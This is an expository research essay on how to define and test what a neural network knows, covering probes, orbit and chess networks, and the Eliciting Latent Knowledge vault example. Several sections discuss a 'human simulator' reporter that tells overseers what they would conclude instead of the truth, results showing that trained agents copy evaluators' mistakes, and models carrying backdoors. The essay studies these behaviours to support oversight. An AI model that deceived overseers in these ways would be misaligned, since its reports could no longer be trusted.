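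They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for formulas that summarised its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

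The researchers found a similar pattern in models trained on moves from the board game Othello. The models' preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong while getting the set of legal moves right. It had recovered little more of the board than it needed to work out which moves were legal.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of the problem with the orbits was how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the network's map of space was still badly distorted, and a circular orbit appeared on it as four fuzzy clouds. Without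 an accurate map, the network could hardly compute the distances that Newton's law requires.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, with some noise in the inputs to make them more robust. They varied how many positions each network could see, then used probes to look for two kinds of quantity. One was the force at each moment, as in Newton's account. The other was the shape of the whole orbit, which Kepler had described as an ellipse before Newton explained why. The table shows the share of the variation that the best probes explained:

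| Positions the network could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | About 90% |
| 100 | About 90% | 99.8% |

The network that saw 100 positions made the more accurate long-range predictions. It represented a general description of each orbit, but Kepler's rather than Newton's. An overseer who looks for one law and does not find it therefore cannot conclude that a model has only a collection of special cases. (This does not overturn the 2025 result, which concerned a different network.)

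The result for two positions is less impressive than it looks. Write $\mathbf{r}_t$ for the planet's position at step $t$. If the time between steps, $\Delta t$, is short, the planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\mathbf{a}_t \approx \frac{\mathbf{r}_{t+1} - 2\mathbf{r}_t + \mathbf{r}_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

The network receives $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ and $\mathbf{r}_t$ and has to output $\mathbf{r}_{t+1}$. The acceleration is a weighted sum of these three positions, and the force is the acceleration times the planet's mass. A probe might therefore find the force by combining the network's prediction with its inputs, even if the network never used the force to make the prediction.

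Even a network that computes the force on a planet at a given moment does not thereby represent the law, which specifies how force depends on mass and distance everywhere. Liu and colleagues make a similar point when they call the network's knowledge implicit. They write that it "knows" the force (the quotation marks are theirs) but does not output Newton's equations, and they could find the force only because they already knew what to look for.

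### A chess network that looks ahead

Some of what a network does well doesn't come from narrow rules. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it had to choose a move in a single forward pass. They wanted to know whether it judged only the current position or also worked out future moves.

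The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the winning line included at least a move by the player, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could replace the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

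Patching the square where the player's next move would end reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10 of 15. If the correct move had a probability of 50% before, its log odds would fall from 0 to −1.88, and its probability to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} \approx 13\%.$$

The researchers left out two squares with obvious effects, the one where the first move ends and the one they had altered. Among the rest, even the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

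Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carried information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The network therefore represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one.

The researchers chose puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, so the results are weak evidence of how the network handles ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

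The network also has a tendency somewhat like the early queen. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The network's look-ahead still worked normally in these puzzles, but 87% of them called for a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

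Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. One could say that the network "thinks it should play safe", which would help an opponent in the same way as the remark about the queen. So the same network can represent a specific future move and then reject it because of a general tendency.

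### Putting a pattern into words

People also know things that they cannot trace to a rule. In 2020, Christiano gave the examples of sensing that Alice does not like you, that some code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is more stable than another. A person asked to justify such an intuition may only be able to say that it belongs to a complex group of intuitions that were built up over a long time and seem to have predicted well. A scientific theory may also be justified only by its predictions, but it is usually simple enough to write down. Christiano was much more worried about intuitions, which leave an overseer with no argument to check.

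Language models can sometimes state a pattern that was only implicit in scattered training examples. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between known cities and another city that appeared only under a code name. None of the examples gave the city's real name, but the trained model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

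Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, showed that this can also work for a model's own habits. They trained models on examples of risky economic choices that were never described as risky, and the models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Other models, trained to write insecure code, could report that their code was insecure. Models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, could sometimes tell that they had one but by default could not say what the trigger was.

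One explanation is that training makes the model connect the examples to a concept it already has, such as Paris or risk-taking, and that both its answers and its description of them depend on this connection. If so, the pattern is no longer spread across many separate rules. But the description and the behaviour could also come from different mechanisms, and a correct description does not show which explanation is right. Vafa and colleagues cite Treutlein and colleagues as evidence that models can infer knowledge from scattered data and apply it. They suggest using their test to check whether such knowledge amounts to a robust model of the world.

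If this depends on existing concepts, models should find it easiest to report patterns that have familiar names. An expert's sense of exactly which towers of cards look stable may follow a pattern that has no name, and a model that had learned that pattern might be no better than the expert at explaining it.

### Three tests for a general fact

Suppose an overseer has found a regularity in what a model does and wants to decide whether the model knows the general fact behind it. One test is whether the model can state the fact. Another is whether a single intervention changes all the ways the model uses it. A third is whether the model extends the fact to new cases. The tests often disagree:

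| System and general fact | Can state it | One intervention changes all uses | Extends it to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy chess program: the queen should come out early | No | No | Yes, after a different reply by Black |
| Pocket calculator: the rules of addition | No | Yes, a change to its adding circuit | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B: how to subtract | Probably, from textbooks | No, the rules overlap | Partly |
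| Orbit network from 2025: Newton's law | No | Not known | To new solar systems, but not to forces |
| Model trained on distances: the city is Paris | Yes | Not known | Yes |

Testing knowledge by asking a system to state what it knows suits language models, but it can overestimate their knowledge. A model trained on many textbooks can explain how to subtract one column at a time, even if it uses heuristics to get its own answers. Correcting a mistake in its explanation might then not improve those answers. The same test would find no knowledge of addition in a calculator, although a calculator adds more reliably than the language model.

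The intervention test comes closest to testing whether the model represents the fact. But an intervention can have wide effects without showing this. Switching off the attention heads that copy the numbers to the end of the prompt would ruin most of Llama's subtractions, even though those heads carry the numbers rather than the rule. A better test is to replace one fact with another and check that every use of it changes to match, as when patching in Lyon makes a model answer "Paris" instead of "Ottawa". For a general law, this would mean changing the law, for example so that force falls with the cube of distance, and finding that all the model's predictions change accordingly.

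Adding something new to a system can also mislead us about what the system already represented. A penalty on early queen moves would change how the toy program opens, even though the original program had no rule about the queen. The experiment on Leela's preference for safe play raises the same doubt. Pushing against the preference changed most of the moves, but the push may have outweighed many separate tendencies that no single state represents.

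The result of the third test depends on which cases count as new. The orbit network did almost perfectly in new solar systems and failed only when the researchers asked for forces instead of positions. New cases can also show that the overseer has misdescribed the regularity. In a chess variant with a piece that combines the moves of a queen and a knight, the toy program would probably bring out that piece first. This would show that its habit concerned pieces with a long reach, which in ordinary chess meant the queen. A large enough set of heuristics could also pass every case the overseer thinks of and still fail on the next one.

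The tests also give different results for Christiano's example of the card towers. A person who is good at predicting which towers will fall may be unable to state a general rule, and there may be no single state in her brain that carries one, but she can judge towers she has never seen. Most people would say she knows which tower will fall. It is less clear that she knows a general fact about towers, just as a model may know that 226 − 68 is 158 but know how to subtract only in the sense that it can recite the textbook.

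## Knowledge as what the model's behaviour depends on

A person who steps back from a tower of cards just before it collapses probably knew it would fall, even if she cannot explain how. Christiano and colleagues used similar evidence to judge what a predictor knows. An appendix to their 2021 report lists seven conditions, most of which concern either the question people ask or how the model's predictions depend on the answer.

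### Seven signs that a model knew better

The conditions apply when a model answers a question and a different answer would have been better. In the vault example, the input might be the footage so far and a sequence of actions that lets a thief take the diamond and show the camera a film of it. When people ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the model answers yes, although the better answer is no.

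Four of the conditions ensure that the model could not simply have misunderstood the question. The question must be plainly about something in the world, both on this input and in the relevant training examples. The two answers must differ greatly, and if they estimate a quantity, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty. Whatever the question is about must have observable effects that people roughly understand. Finally, the model must know how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases.

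These four conditions exclude arguments about meaning. The diamond is clearly gone if a thief quickly swaps it for a fake, but it is less clear whether it is gone if someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. Christiano and colleagues also discuss an AI system that knows viruses cause flu and has to answer questions from people who blame miasma, or bad air. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure, because people's idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

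The other three conditions concern how the model uses the fact. They refer to the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For the predictor, the loss measures how badly its forecast fits the footage.

- The fact must be relevant to the loss. The best output depends on it, and if the fact had been different, the losses of different outputs would have been very different too.
- Some feature of the model's computation must track the fact reliably, and the model must get a lower loss because of this correlation.
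- The fact must make a difference on the input in question. The model's output there gets a much lower loss than it would have got if the other answer had been right, and the same feature is responsible.

A common loss is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose the predictor infers that a film will be playing and gives a 90% probability to footage that shows a diamond. The film plays, and the loss is $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$. If the thief had taken the diamond without touching the camera, the footage would have shown an empty pedestal. The predictor gave this at most 10%, so its loss would have been at least $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.3$. Its forecast fits a theft with tampering much better than a theft without it.

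The loss alone does not show that the predictor knew about the tampering. A predictor that wrongly expected the guards to stop the thief would also forecast a diamond and get the same low loss. That predictor fails the last condition because its forecast did not come from the feature that usually tracks tampering.

Christiano and colleagues regarded a case that clearly meets all seven conditions as compelling evidence against a proposed method. They did not regard any of the conditions as necessary for knowledge, and they could imagine a model that meets all seven and still does not seem to know the answer. They did not know how to test for the conditions in an arbitrary model, and they did not expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it.

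### Christiano's shorter definition

Christiano gave a shorter version in a reply to Demski, who had proposed three levels of knowledge. In Christiano's version, a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to get a lower loss. "In order to" need not imply intention, since training tends to strengthen whatever lowers the loss.

This definition credits a model with less knowledge than the definition of L-knowledge does. The owner of the book about SuperSort has L-knowledge of the algorithm if a short, fast program could read it off the page, whereas Christiano's definition requires her to use the algorithm, though she need not be aware of using it. The man who believes in water-demons can know chemistry in this sense, as long as his predictions depend on it.

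Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise and called this the main way in which the whole problem was not well defined. He thought the imprecision did little harm to the search for flaws in proposed methods, but that people who argue the problem is unsolvable often rely on cases in which it is hard to tell whether the model knows something.

The short version also leaves out the condition about the particular input, so it is unclear whether a model's behaviour has to depend on X for that input or only in general.

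### Gliders and cells

A reporter may have a lot to work out even if it only has to pass on facts that the predictor uses. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life. All other cells die or stay dead.

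People living in such a world might see only the number of live cells in each region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and explain what they see in terms of a few kinds of object. One kind, which players of the real game call a glider, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor has instead learned the rules for cells. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that do not fit the counts so far, and uses the rest to forecast future counts.

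The predictor has no variable for gliders. But its forecasts depend on them, because a glider that moves into another region takes its live cells with it. By Christiano's definition, the predictor therefore knows about gliders. To report what it knows, the direct translator has to look up the pattern of cells that makes up a glider and search each history for that pattern. If $p(h)$ is the probability of history $h$, the translator computes

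$$P(\text{glider at place } s \text{ and time } t) = \sum_{h \text{ with the pattern at } s,\,t} p(h).$$

Suppose three histories remain, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the first and third contain a glider at the right place and time. The translator should answer 70%, a number the predictor never had to compute.

The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the forecast counts. It needs information about how objects behave, but not about which cells they consist of. If the objects are large, it can therefore be shorter and faster than the direct translator, which has to store the whole pattern and check every cell. For a pattern of 10,000 cells, the translator needs about 2,000 times as much information as for a glider, while a rule such as "it moves diagonally" might stay the same. Training that favours simple or fast reporters could therefore produce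 the human simulator.

### What the predictor knows about the other side of the screen

The researcher who devised the L-score objected that Christiano's definition excludes some of the knowledge that people originally wanted to extract. By this definition, the predictor does not know where the diamond is behind a permanent screen, even if its activations track all of the diamond's movements, because tracking it there cannot lower the loss.

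The objection also applies to the film of the diamond. The camera shows the same film whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it behind, so the loss is about 0.15 either way. On this input, the predictor can meet the last of the seven conditions for the tampering but not for the theft. Yet Christiano and colleagues say that a predictor that forecasts reassuring footage because a convincing fake has replaced the diamond very likely understands that the diamond is gone. This is consistent with the conditions only because they do not treat them as necessary.

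One reply is to ask what causes the footage instead of asking about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to distinguish the normal explanation for reassuring footage from all the others, such as a camera pointed at a moving picture. When a robbery looks normal on camera, usually someone has worked hard to make it look that way, and a predictor has to take this into account to forecast the footage correctly. If people learn that the camera will be pointed at a moving picture, they can reject the plan without knowing how the trick works. This works well for choosing between plans, but it doesn't help someone find out whether the diamond is still there.

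It also matters whether the screen might come down. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it will fall before the end of the forecast, and that without tracking the diamond, the predictor could only guess whether it was there, with a probability of 50% each way. Tracking it perfectly would reduce the loss by 1 in the cases where the screen falls, since $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ and $-\log_2 1 = 0$. The average saving is

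$$0.02 \times 1 = 0.02.$$

Even this small benefit means that the forecast depends on the diamond.

A more promising reply requires only that the feature lower the loss in general. When the camera works, a predictor that tracks the diamond makes better forecasts. If the same feature keeps tracking the diamond behind the screen, it seems reasonable to say that the predictor knows where the diamond is. This account fits a predictor that simulates the whole room the same way whether or not the camera can see it.

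But training does not keep the feature accurate behind the screen, because the footage never reveals a mistake there. A predictor whose feature left the diamond at its last visible position would forecast the footage equally well. Telling the two predictors apart would require examining their activations in cases where people know by other means what happened behind the screen. Under the weaker requirement, the predictor can therefore count as knowing about the diamond, but its behaviour no longer shows whether it knows.

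The same researcher also worried that the definition could credit the predictor with too much knowledge, since it may lower its loss by using heuristics or assumptions. For example, if thieves come only at night, a feature that tracks darkness also tracks thefts to some extent and improves the forecasts. The seven conditions deal with this partly by requiring the correlation to be robust, and a theft at noon would break it. But if no daytime theft occurs in training or testing, the predictor would behave the same whether it knew about thefts or only about the time of day.

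### Facts that the predictor never combined

Christiano also hoped that his definition would limit how complex an honest reporter has to be. At worst, the reporter could reproduce the part of the predictor that uses the knowledge and then connect the results to human concepts. Writing $C$ for complexity, this suggests that

$$C(\text{reporter}) \le C(\text{predictor}) + C(\text{human model of the world}).$$

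The objection is that this limit seems to cover only facts that the predictor explicitly represents. If the reporter may pass on only those facts, it cannot report whether the diamond is inside the vault, because the predictor has never compared the diamond's position with the walls. Allowing the reporter to draw conclusions as well would put no limit on how many it could draw or how much computation they could take.

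Christiano has a good answer for the diamond. The human model already includes the idea of being inside the SmartVault, so the reporter only has to check which of the predictor's tracked positions lie within the walls. The extra complexity comes from the human concept, which the formula already includes.

The answer is less convincing for questions that people can ask but cannot easily answer. The question "Is the number of dust grains in the vault prime?" is clear, and people know how to check whether a number is prime. A program that counts the grains and runs this check can be short, so the limit may well hold if complexity means the length of the program. But a limit on length does not limit running time, which for large enough numbers could be longer than anyone can wait.

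It is also hard to say whether the predictor itself knows the combined fact. At first it seems to, because its behaviour depends on whether the diamond is inside the vault, even though no single state represents that fact. If the diamond were outside, its coordinates would be different, and normally so would the forecast.

However, this reasoning would also imply that the predictor knows the prime factors of RSA-2048. Suppose someone has painted RSA-2048 on the wall of the vault, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show its digits. If the smaller prime factor had ended in a different digit, the painted number would have been different, and the same forecast would have been wrong. The forecast therefore depends on the factors just as it depends on whether the diamond is inside. The factors are relevant to the loss and make a difference on this input.

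Only the condition about tracking can exclude the factors, and whether it does depends on what counts as a feature of the computation. If any function of the activations can be a feature, the factors count, because the digits determine them. If a feature has to be easy to compute from the activations, the comparison of coordinates counts but the factors do not, which is surely more sensible. But then what the predictor knows depends on how much computation a feature takes, so a definition based on behaviour still needs a limit on computation.

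### What a plan relies on

In Demski's informal definition, a system has planning-knowledge of a fact if its plans importantly rely on that fact. This means roughly that if the fact were different, the system would take different actions, presumably to reach a similar goal. Demski conjectured that planning-knowledge implies L-knowledge for some fairly low L. If he is right, a reporter that passes on everything with a low L-score will reveal the facts that a harmful plan relies on, though perhaps not the facts that the system neglects.

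Simple cases support the conjecture. Suppose the vault's system locks the east door when a thief approaches from the east and the west door when a thief approaches from the west. A very short program can compute the thief's location from which door the system locks. In a more complicated system, the same command might mean different things depending on hundreds of other conditions, and a program would need to check all of them to recover the thief's location. The system's actions would still depend on the thief, but it is not obvious that the L-score would be low.

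The conjecture also doesn't account well for uncertainty, because a system can reasonably plan around an estimate that is sometimes wrong, while L-knowledge allows no errors.

The example of the number on the wall shows that whether a system has planning-knowledge can depend on what "importantly" means. Suppose the painted number is also the door code, and the system copies it into a keypad. If the number's factors had been different, the system would have typed a different number to open the same door. If this is enough for planning-knowledge, the conjecture is probably false, because nobody knows of a short, fast program that finds the factors. If it is not enough, someone has to explain why relying on a number is different from relying on its factors. The obvious explanation is that the system never uses the factors in its computation, but then its actions alone are not enough to determine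 whether it has planning-knowledge.

In the vault, the search procedure chooses actions only by their predicted footage. Its plans cannot rely on anything that does not affect that footage, such as the diamond's position behind a permanent screen. For the same reason, the search will not favour a plan because it protects the diamond there.

### Acting as if something is true

In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief that also depends on behaviour but does not require a lower loss. Under this definition, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim to be false. The definition resembles the dispositionalist views of Stalnaker and Marcus, and researchers can apply it to a system without understanding the system's internals.

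Unlike knowledge, belief can be false. If a model learns from artificial documents that cakes bake at 450°F, and writes that temperature into the code for an oven, it believes the claim by this definition but does not know it by the standards of the 2021 report, which require a correlation with how things are.

The permanent screen causes the same difficulty here. If the predictor would forecast the same footage even after observing that the diamond was gone, it has no belief about the diamond in this sense.

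This definition also raises a difficulty for systems that only answer questions. When the footage looks normal, a human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, even if it has observed the theft, because a person who saw only the footage would be fooled. By this definition, the simulator believes neither that the diamond is safe nor that it is gone, so its answer does not contradict any belief. This makes it hard to accuse the simulator of dishonesty, which is the main complaint against it.

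In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal representation in a language model counts as a belief. Accuracy means that the representation generally matches the truth, at least on subjects where the model should be well informed. Coherence means that it fits together logically, so that the model does not represent both a claim and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects. Use means that the representation affects what the model does.

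Earlier experiments show why one standard is not enough. Consistency-based methods tested only for coherence and found features unrelated to knowledge. Probes could accurately read the country from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the end of questions about capitals, but the model was not using that information there.

The use criterion is close to the 2021 condition that a feature must lower the loss, though a representation can affect a model's output without improving it. Uniformity has no counterpart among the seven conditions, which deal with one fact at a time. It is especially useful to an overseer with a probe, because a probe trained on facts that people can check helps little with other facts if the model represents them differently.

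### Beliefs as a causal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat an agent's beliefs as separate from its answers. They assume that each agent has a causal model of the world, made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and probabilities. They use this assumption instead of the 2023 paper's definition of belief, and cite that paper only for the point that AI agents may have incentives to deceive people.

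Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but not of sunshine. It can use its causal model to work out how likely it is that the sun was shining. An honest answer to a question about a variable $Y$ is whichever value the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed:

$$\text{honest answer} = \arg\max_y P_A(Y = y \mid \text{observations}).$$

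$P_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities. If the agent gives sunshine 60%, rain 20% and fog 20%, the honest answer is that the sun was shining, though that may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes. When he overrules their correct report that a player was onside, he is honest because he says what he believes, but what he says is false.

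Under this definition, an agent can believe one thing and report another, which the 2023 definition did not allow for a system that only answers questions. But applying it requires finding out what the agent's causal model is. For this, Friedl and colleagues rely partly on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which uses behaviour across many different conditions. For almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that adapts nearly optimally to every change must have learned a nearly correct causal model. For example, if the weather agent learns that its wind gauge is stuck at zero, it should ignore the gauge and judge the wind from its other measurements.

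The theorem applies only if the best policy varies with conditions. This requirement is like the 2021 requirement that a fact be relevant to the loss, but it applies to the whole environment.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that these include the variables people ask about. These two assumptions remove the difficulties with gliders and factors. A predictor that has variables for cells but none for gliders does not fit them, and Friedl and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

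They also assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model. In one example, a drone and the person supervising it receive the same laser measurements, but only the drone's AI can use them to tell the size and distance of objects. The paper attributes this to the AI's better model of the world. A footnote mentions that an AI might instead be better at reasoning with the same model, perhaps because it has more computing power, but sets that possibility aside. Under this assumption, an agent believes whatever its model makes most probable, however much computation it would take to find out, which is a probabilistic version of the omniscience in Hintikka's logic.

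Under these assumptions, Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training an agent with feedback on its answers. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will copy those mistakes instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, honest answers and answers the evaluator would accept earn the same reward throughout training. A training method that selects agents only by their performance may then produce an agent that gives either kind of answer.

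The second result gives a precise form to a problem that the 2021 report had described with the direct translator and the human simulator. It shows that such training cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show that honesty is unlikely. It also does not apply to methods that examine the agent's internal computation, or that favour one kind of agent for some other reason. Christiano had warned that impossibility arguments tend to depend on cases where it is unclear what the model knows, but this result avoids such cases by stipulating what the agent believes.

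The results also don't count against defining knowledge by behaviour. They concern feedback on the answers people receive, whereas in Christiano's definition the behaviour that matters for the vault is the predictor's forecasts. A direct translator and a human simulator can be attached to the same predictor, and its forecasts and knowledge are the same in both cases.

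## How each definition classifies the same six examples

Researchers often decide what a trained network knows by training a second model to extract information from it. The result depends on what kind of second model they allow and what data they train it on. This practice has produced three more definitions of a network's knowledge, based on usable information, decodability and trainability.

### Training a reader

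Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, such messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt them, because the theory puts no limit on the reader's computing power. Xu and colleagues instead let the user of the theory choose a family $V$ of predictors that the reader may use, such as all linear models. Let $Y$ be the fact to predict and $X$ the state to predict it from. $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach with the help of $X$, and $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without. Usable information is the difference:

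$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as Shannon's measure. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. For example, a reader who cannot break a code learns much more from the decrypted text than from the encrypted text. This is impossible in Shannon's theory, where processing a message never adds information. Usable information also depends on which quantity is used to predict the other. A reader with ordinary computing power can calculate the product of two primes, but can learn almost nothing about the primes from a large enough product.

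Decodability is a simpler standard, under which a model knows a fact if a restricted probe can read the fact from its activations accurately enough. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a long dispute about this restriction. Some researchers favour linear probes because they are less likely to memorise their training examples, while others reply that a network may store some properties in a form that no linear probe can read. The paper uses a probe with one hidden layer of 50 neurons as a compromise. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies linear and nonlinear probes to the same activations and treats the difference in accuracy as a sign of how the network stores the property. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey,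 warns that complex probes may find features that the network itself does not use.

Under the third definition, trainability, a model knows a fact if people can train the model, or a probe attached to it, to report the fact using only labels they can produce themselves. The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which made systematic errors only when the prompt named Bob, show how this differs from decodability. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts that named Alice and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. A probe trained with correct labels for Bob's prompts scored about 0.86, almost the same as one for Alice's. The probe trained on Bob's prompts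 measures decodability, but an overseer could not train it, because Bob's prompts stand for cases in which nobody has correct labels.

Trainability depends on how good the labels are. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. Even perfect labels guarantee nothing about cases outside the training set, as Friedl and colleagues proved for training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. Training can also teach a model a new fact, so success does not always show that the model already knew it.

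### Do two bits differ?

Suppose a model's activations carry two independent numbers, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each has its own direction, so one weighted sum of the activations gives $a$ and another gives $b$. Does the model know whether $a$ and $b$ differ?

| $a$ | $b$ | Do they differ? | Linear threshold: $a + b > 0.5$ | Small network: $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
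| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes (wrong) | No |

No straight line on a graph of $a$ against $b$ separates the two cases where $a$ and $b$ match from the two where they differ, so the best linear threshold classifies 3 of the 4 cases correctly.

Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, does worse than that suggests. Take the weighted sum $2(a + b) - 1$, which leads to the same answers as the threshold in the table. It gives the right answer a probability of 73% in three cases, for a loss of 0.45 bits each, but only 4.7% in the fourth, for a loss of 4.40. The average is

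$$\frac{3 \times 0.45 + 4.40}{4} \approx 1.44 \text{ bits}.$$

Predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 1 bit, and logistic regression can't do better. Starting from there, putting more weight on $a$ improves the predictions when $b$ is 0 and worsens them equally when $b$ is 1. A reader who sees neither number can get the same loss by predicting 50% every time, so the usable information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

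A network with one hidden layer needs only two hidden neurons. One computes $\max(0, a - b)$ and the other $\max(0, b - a)$, and their sum is 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match. The network can turn this sum into a probability arbitrarily close to certainty, which brings the loss down to 0 and the usable information up to 1 bit. So whether the same activations hold all the usable information about the question or none depends on the reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a state can carry a lot of information but very little that a given reader can use.

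The result also changes if the model computes $|a - b|$ itself and stores the answer in a third direction. Logistic regression then finds the full bit, so in this case a linear reader distinguishes a fact the model has computed from one that is merely computable.

Real models seem to compute such facts surprisingly often. One researcher put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained the word "not", and gave them to the language model Llama 2 13B. A linear probe on the model's middle layers detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although the model has no obvious use for that fact. After the researcher shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy a linear probe can reach from the two separate features alone. The model's computation had evidently produced the combined feature, perhaps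 as a by-product of something else. A successful linear probe is therefore some evidence that the model has computed a fact, but weak evidence that the model uses it.

### The table

Three of the examples concern facts that never change: Canada's capital, one product and one number's factors. A constant leaves no uncertainty for a reader to reduce, and a probe could have the answer built in. For usable information, probes and L-knowledge, the table therefore treats each fact as one instance of something that varies, such as the capital of whichever country the prompt names. It also assumes that the subject has come up but the model has done no new work on it, as when a bill in the prompt lists 26 boxes at 37 dollars each without a total.

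The table uses a linear probe. Behavioural dependence means that the model gets a lower loss on this input because a feature that is easy to compute from its activations tracks the fact. "Depends" means that the definition requires a further choice to give an answer, and that reasonable choices lead to different answers.

| Definition | Ottawa | Diamond in the vault | 26 × 37 | Factors of RSA-2048 | Early queen | Behind the screen |
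|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking or transfer | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usable information | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Depends | Yes |
| Restricted probe | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trainability | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Behavioural dependence | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| L-knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing that one knows | Yes | No | Depends | No | No | No |
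| Anything inferable from the state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Demski never formalised knowing that one knows, so the entries in that row are judgement calls. The definitions agree only about Ottawa.

### The diamond in the vault

The predictor represents where the diamond is and where the walls are, but has not compared them. This is the two-bit problem again, with positions instead of bits. Suppose the vault lies between 10 and 20 metres along a corridor, and the diamond may be at 5, 15 or 25 metres. A linear probe can test whether the diamond is past one wall, but the diamond is inside only if it is past the first wall and short of the second. A probe with a hidden layer can make both comparisons and combine them. Usable information is therefore low if the readers are linear probes and high if they include probes with a hidden layer.

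The linear probe's "no" also depends on which end the thieves leave by. If they always leave by the far end, the diamond is always at 15 or 25 metres, so one threshold is enough and the answer becomes "yes", although the predictor is the same. This is a good reason to give the "no" little weight. Behavioural dependence gives a more stable answer here, since the predictor's forecasts normally vary with whether the diamond is inside.

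People can check the fact if someone can walk in and look. Trainability is harder to settle. People can label many ordinary days, but the direct translator and the human simulator both fit those labels, and the definition does not determine which one training will produce.

### The two calculations

Usable information comes in degrees, and 26 × 37 shows how misleading a high value can be. Suppose the activations carry both numbers in separate directions, and someone fits a linear reader to all pairs of two-digit numbers. The best formula is

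$$\text{product} \approx 54.5\,(a + b) - 2{,}970.$$

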